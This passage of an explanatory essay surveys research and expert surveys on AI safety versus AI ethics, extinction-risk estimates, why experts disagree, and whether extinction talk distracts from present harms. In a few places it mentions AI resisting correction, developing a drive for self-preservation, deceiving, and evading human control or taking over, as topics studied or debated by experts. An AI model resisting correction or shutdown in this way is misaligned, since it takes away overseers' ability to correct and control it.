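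Silva looked instead at the content of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 34 papers (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%), and in the last year it overtook ethics, which had 1,213. Of the 2,182 safety papers over the whole period, eight mentioned race in their title or abstract, and none named Black communities.

Silva acknowledges that the definitions partly produce this result. The language model that sorted the papers was told to put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of highly capable systems. Silva therefore adds three measures meant to be independent of the sorting. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on it, because the rule had already put most papers on racial bias under ethics. The place of publication is better evidence. Of the 254 papers that focused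 on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers. The vocabulary is also fairly strong evidence, since only three of the 254 described racial harm in safety terms.

The best evidence for Silva's complaint is a handful of papers on faults in safety techniques. They found that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that wrongly blocks people because of their dialect doesn't work properly, yet the researchers framed the problem as one of ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found other such conflicts, and suggest that the two fields jointly study how their safeguards interfere with each other.

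Catastrophe is nearly as rare a topic as race in these safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about deception, biological risk, controlling untrusted models, or testing for dangerous capabilities. Papers on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72%.

An earlier review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), had similar findings. It covered 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers published before November 2023. Of the eight concerns it identified, the most common was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that resists correction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. But their search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which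 was bound to find many papers about bad data because statisticians routinely call a method robust if it copes with such data.

Both counts also miss much of the work on catastrophe, which often appears in company reports, preprints and web forums. Silva's model used only abstracts, and a researcher who studies interpretability out of fear of an AI takeover may not mention that fear in one. These studies show that peer-reviewed safety papers are usually about defects in present-day models, but they can't show that safety researchers don't care about extinction.

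Published safety and ethics papers differ more in whether they study models or people than in whether they address future catastrophe or present harms. In Silva's data, 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 69% of ethics papers, and about 1% included a study of human subjects, compared with 11% of ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

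Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on many of the same problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, data of unknown origin, changed conditions, malicious use and weak governance. The overlap is most direct on human values. About a third of both the bridging and the confrontational papers discuss moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones, and the shares are similar for methods of learning what people want. The bridging papers discuss whose values a system should learn, while the confrontational ones express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers is about making models robust to attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

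### What experts say the probability is

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning venues since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some respondents were asked, "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." This wording is close to the usual definition of existential risk because it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Other respondents, chosen at random, got a version that named a different cause or set a time limit.

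| What the question asked about | 2022 mean | 2022 median | 2023 mean | 2023 median | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% | 1,321 |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% | 661 |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 14.4% | 5% | 655 |

The same survey indicates that many researchers worry about both extinction and present harms. When asked which of 11 developments deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose false information, such as deepfakes, and 71% chose worsening economic inequality. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Their answers were about the same whether they saw a definition of such research that included reducing bias as an example or an older one that didn't.

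Critics have objected to both the survey's extinction question and its sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that the question's framing is misleading. Others suspect that mainly worried people reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that 15% of those invited took part, that the invitation never mentioned risk, and that about 95% of those who started finished. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median answer of 5%. This is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the figure, but it is also a reason not to call the figure expert knowledge, because people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else.

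These numbers are out of date, since the 2023 respondents had used nothing more capable than GPT-4. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote the FAQ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer figures, from May and June 2026. It contains forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, under different rates of AI progress. In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the "rapid" scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

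| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who gave the two scenarios equal odds, and ignored everything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at about 6%. The institute's question covers different outcomes from the AI Impacts question, though this figure is similar to the AI Impacts median. The institute asked about global catastrophic risk, which would include a pandemic from which humanity recovered but not a permanent, bloodless takeover.

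The institute also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record at predicting world events) said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. This result offers no evidence that alarming headlines have made the public overestimate the dangers of AI.

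### Why the average answer is weak evidence

In the AI Impacts table, the median probability in the second row is twice the one in the first, in both years. Logically it can't be higher, because if people's failure to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version of the question. But the more vivid description of the cause evidently raised the number, which means that many respondents were making up an answer on the spot rather than reporting a belief they already held. AI Impacts found a similar effect with dates: researchers put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task in either 17 or 34 years, depending on whether they were asked for a year or for a probability.

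Adding more respondents doesn't fix this. If each person's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two people's errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error among $n$ people is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If people are typically wrong by 23 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of 1,321 answers would typically be wrong by only 0.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average would typically be wrong by about 11.5 points, and asking a million more people would hardly help. Some correlation is likely because AI researchers read the same papers and use the same systems. Nobody can detect a shared error in extinction forecasts by comparing them with outcomes, as weather forecasters can with theirs.

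The survey figures also depend on which average is used and who is asked. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean in the first row up to 16.2%, more than three times the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began, with a mean of 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced for more than two years, so there is no way to tell how much each factor contributed to the higher mean.

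Respondents may also be bad at small probabilities, and write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". That would be a serious error for any decision that depends on whether the risk is nearer 5% or 0.01%.

AI Impacts accepts that its figures are rough estimates. Its more modest case for them is that they show some people who work on AI do worry about extinction, contrary to what people used to say. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. This is strong evidence about what researchers think, and it justifies looking into the danger, as Price recommends, but it can't replace an argument about how a takeover would happen.

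### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' P(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Of 1,090 people invited, 111 replied, most of them academic researchers. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive for self-preservation. This is roughly the disagreement over the causal test, so the experts seem to disagree more about whether machines could resist correction than about how bad extinction would be.

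Field attributes the scepticism to unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, which understates their familiarity with it.) Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

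The evidence for this explanation is thin. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% figure represents around four people. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. It is also unclear whether the knowledge or the opinion came first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about AI or other technology. None clearly changed anyone's mind. A single excerpt can teach only a little, but one would expect it to have some effect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism.

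The clusters also overlap more than one would expect from their names. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so a fair number must have held both opinions. The two are consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve work.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The *Nature* editorial that Price criticized told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The extinction statement provoked much of this complaint, but the complaint has continued since. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that he had a thousand other worries about things already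 on their way. His main example was jobs. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. He said that if the panic is all about AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assumes that such talk attracts attention, that this attention comes from present harms rather than unrelated topics, and that the loss changes what somebody does. The second assumption is the doubtful one, because alarm about one danger of a technology might just as well make people curious about its other dangers.

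Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group saw five news headlines with opening lines about existential risk, another saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

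Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, concern about AI's capacity for immediate harm rose a little. People thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

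In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They ran a third, larger experiment partly to check such results, and in it the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The margin of error in that experiment makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

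In these experiments, reading a few alarming headlines didn't make people stop caring about bias. But participants could rate every danger highly, so the ratings don't test the critics' claim that attention is limited. Participants also answered soon after reading, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do.

### Budgets and laws

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulation. Experiments can't settle this, because researchers can randomly assign headlines to individual readers but not warnings to parliaments. They can only look at what happened after 2023 and guess what would have happened without the warnings.

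*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the premises of the distraction argument and finds them largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns had held steady or grown alongside talk of existential risk. Much evidence supports this. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Two days later, on the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work centred on present harms, though they did not say when they would spend it. Silva's counts show no collapse in research either. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, faster than the conferences grew. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2%.

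Growth in spending on present harms doesn't refute the critics, though. ChatGPT drew attention to every question about AI at the same time, so this spending might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Suppose funders spent $100 million on AI's risks before 2023, including $60 million on present harms, and $200 million afterwards, including $80 million on present harms. Spending on present harms would have risen by a third, while its share fell from 60% to 40%. Each side could cite one of these changes, but neither change shows how talk of extinction affected spending.

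Individual decisions are easier to trace than totals. The organizers of the Bletchley summit focused on extreme risks and wrote that other bodies were better placed to deal with bias, a mild example of what the critics describe. Even so, one of the summit's four discussions of risk covered fairness and civil rights. Britain's institute dropped its work on bias in 2025, when officials were talking less about extinction, which is the opposite of what the critics' theory would predict.
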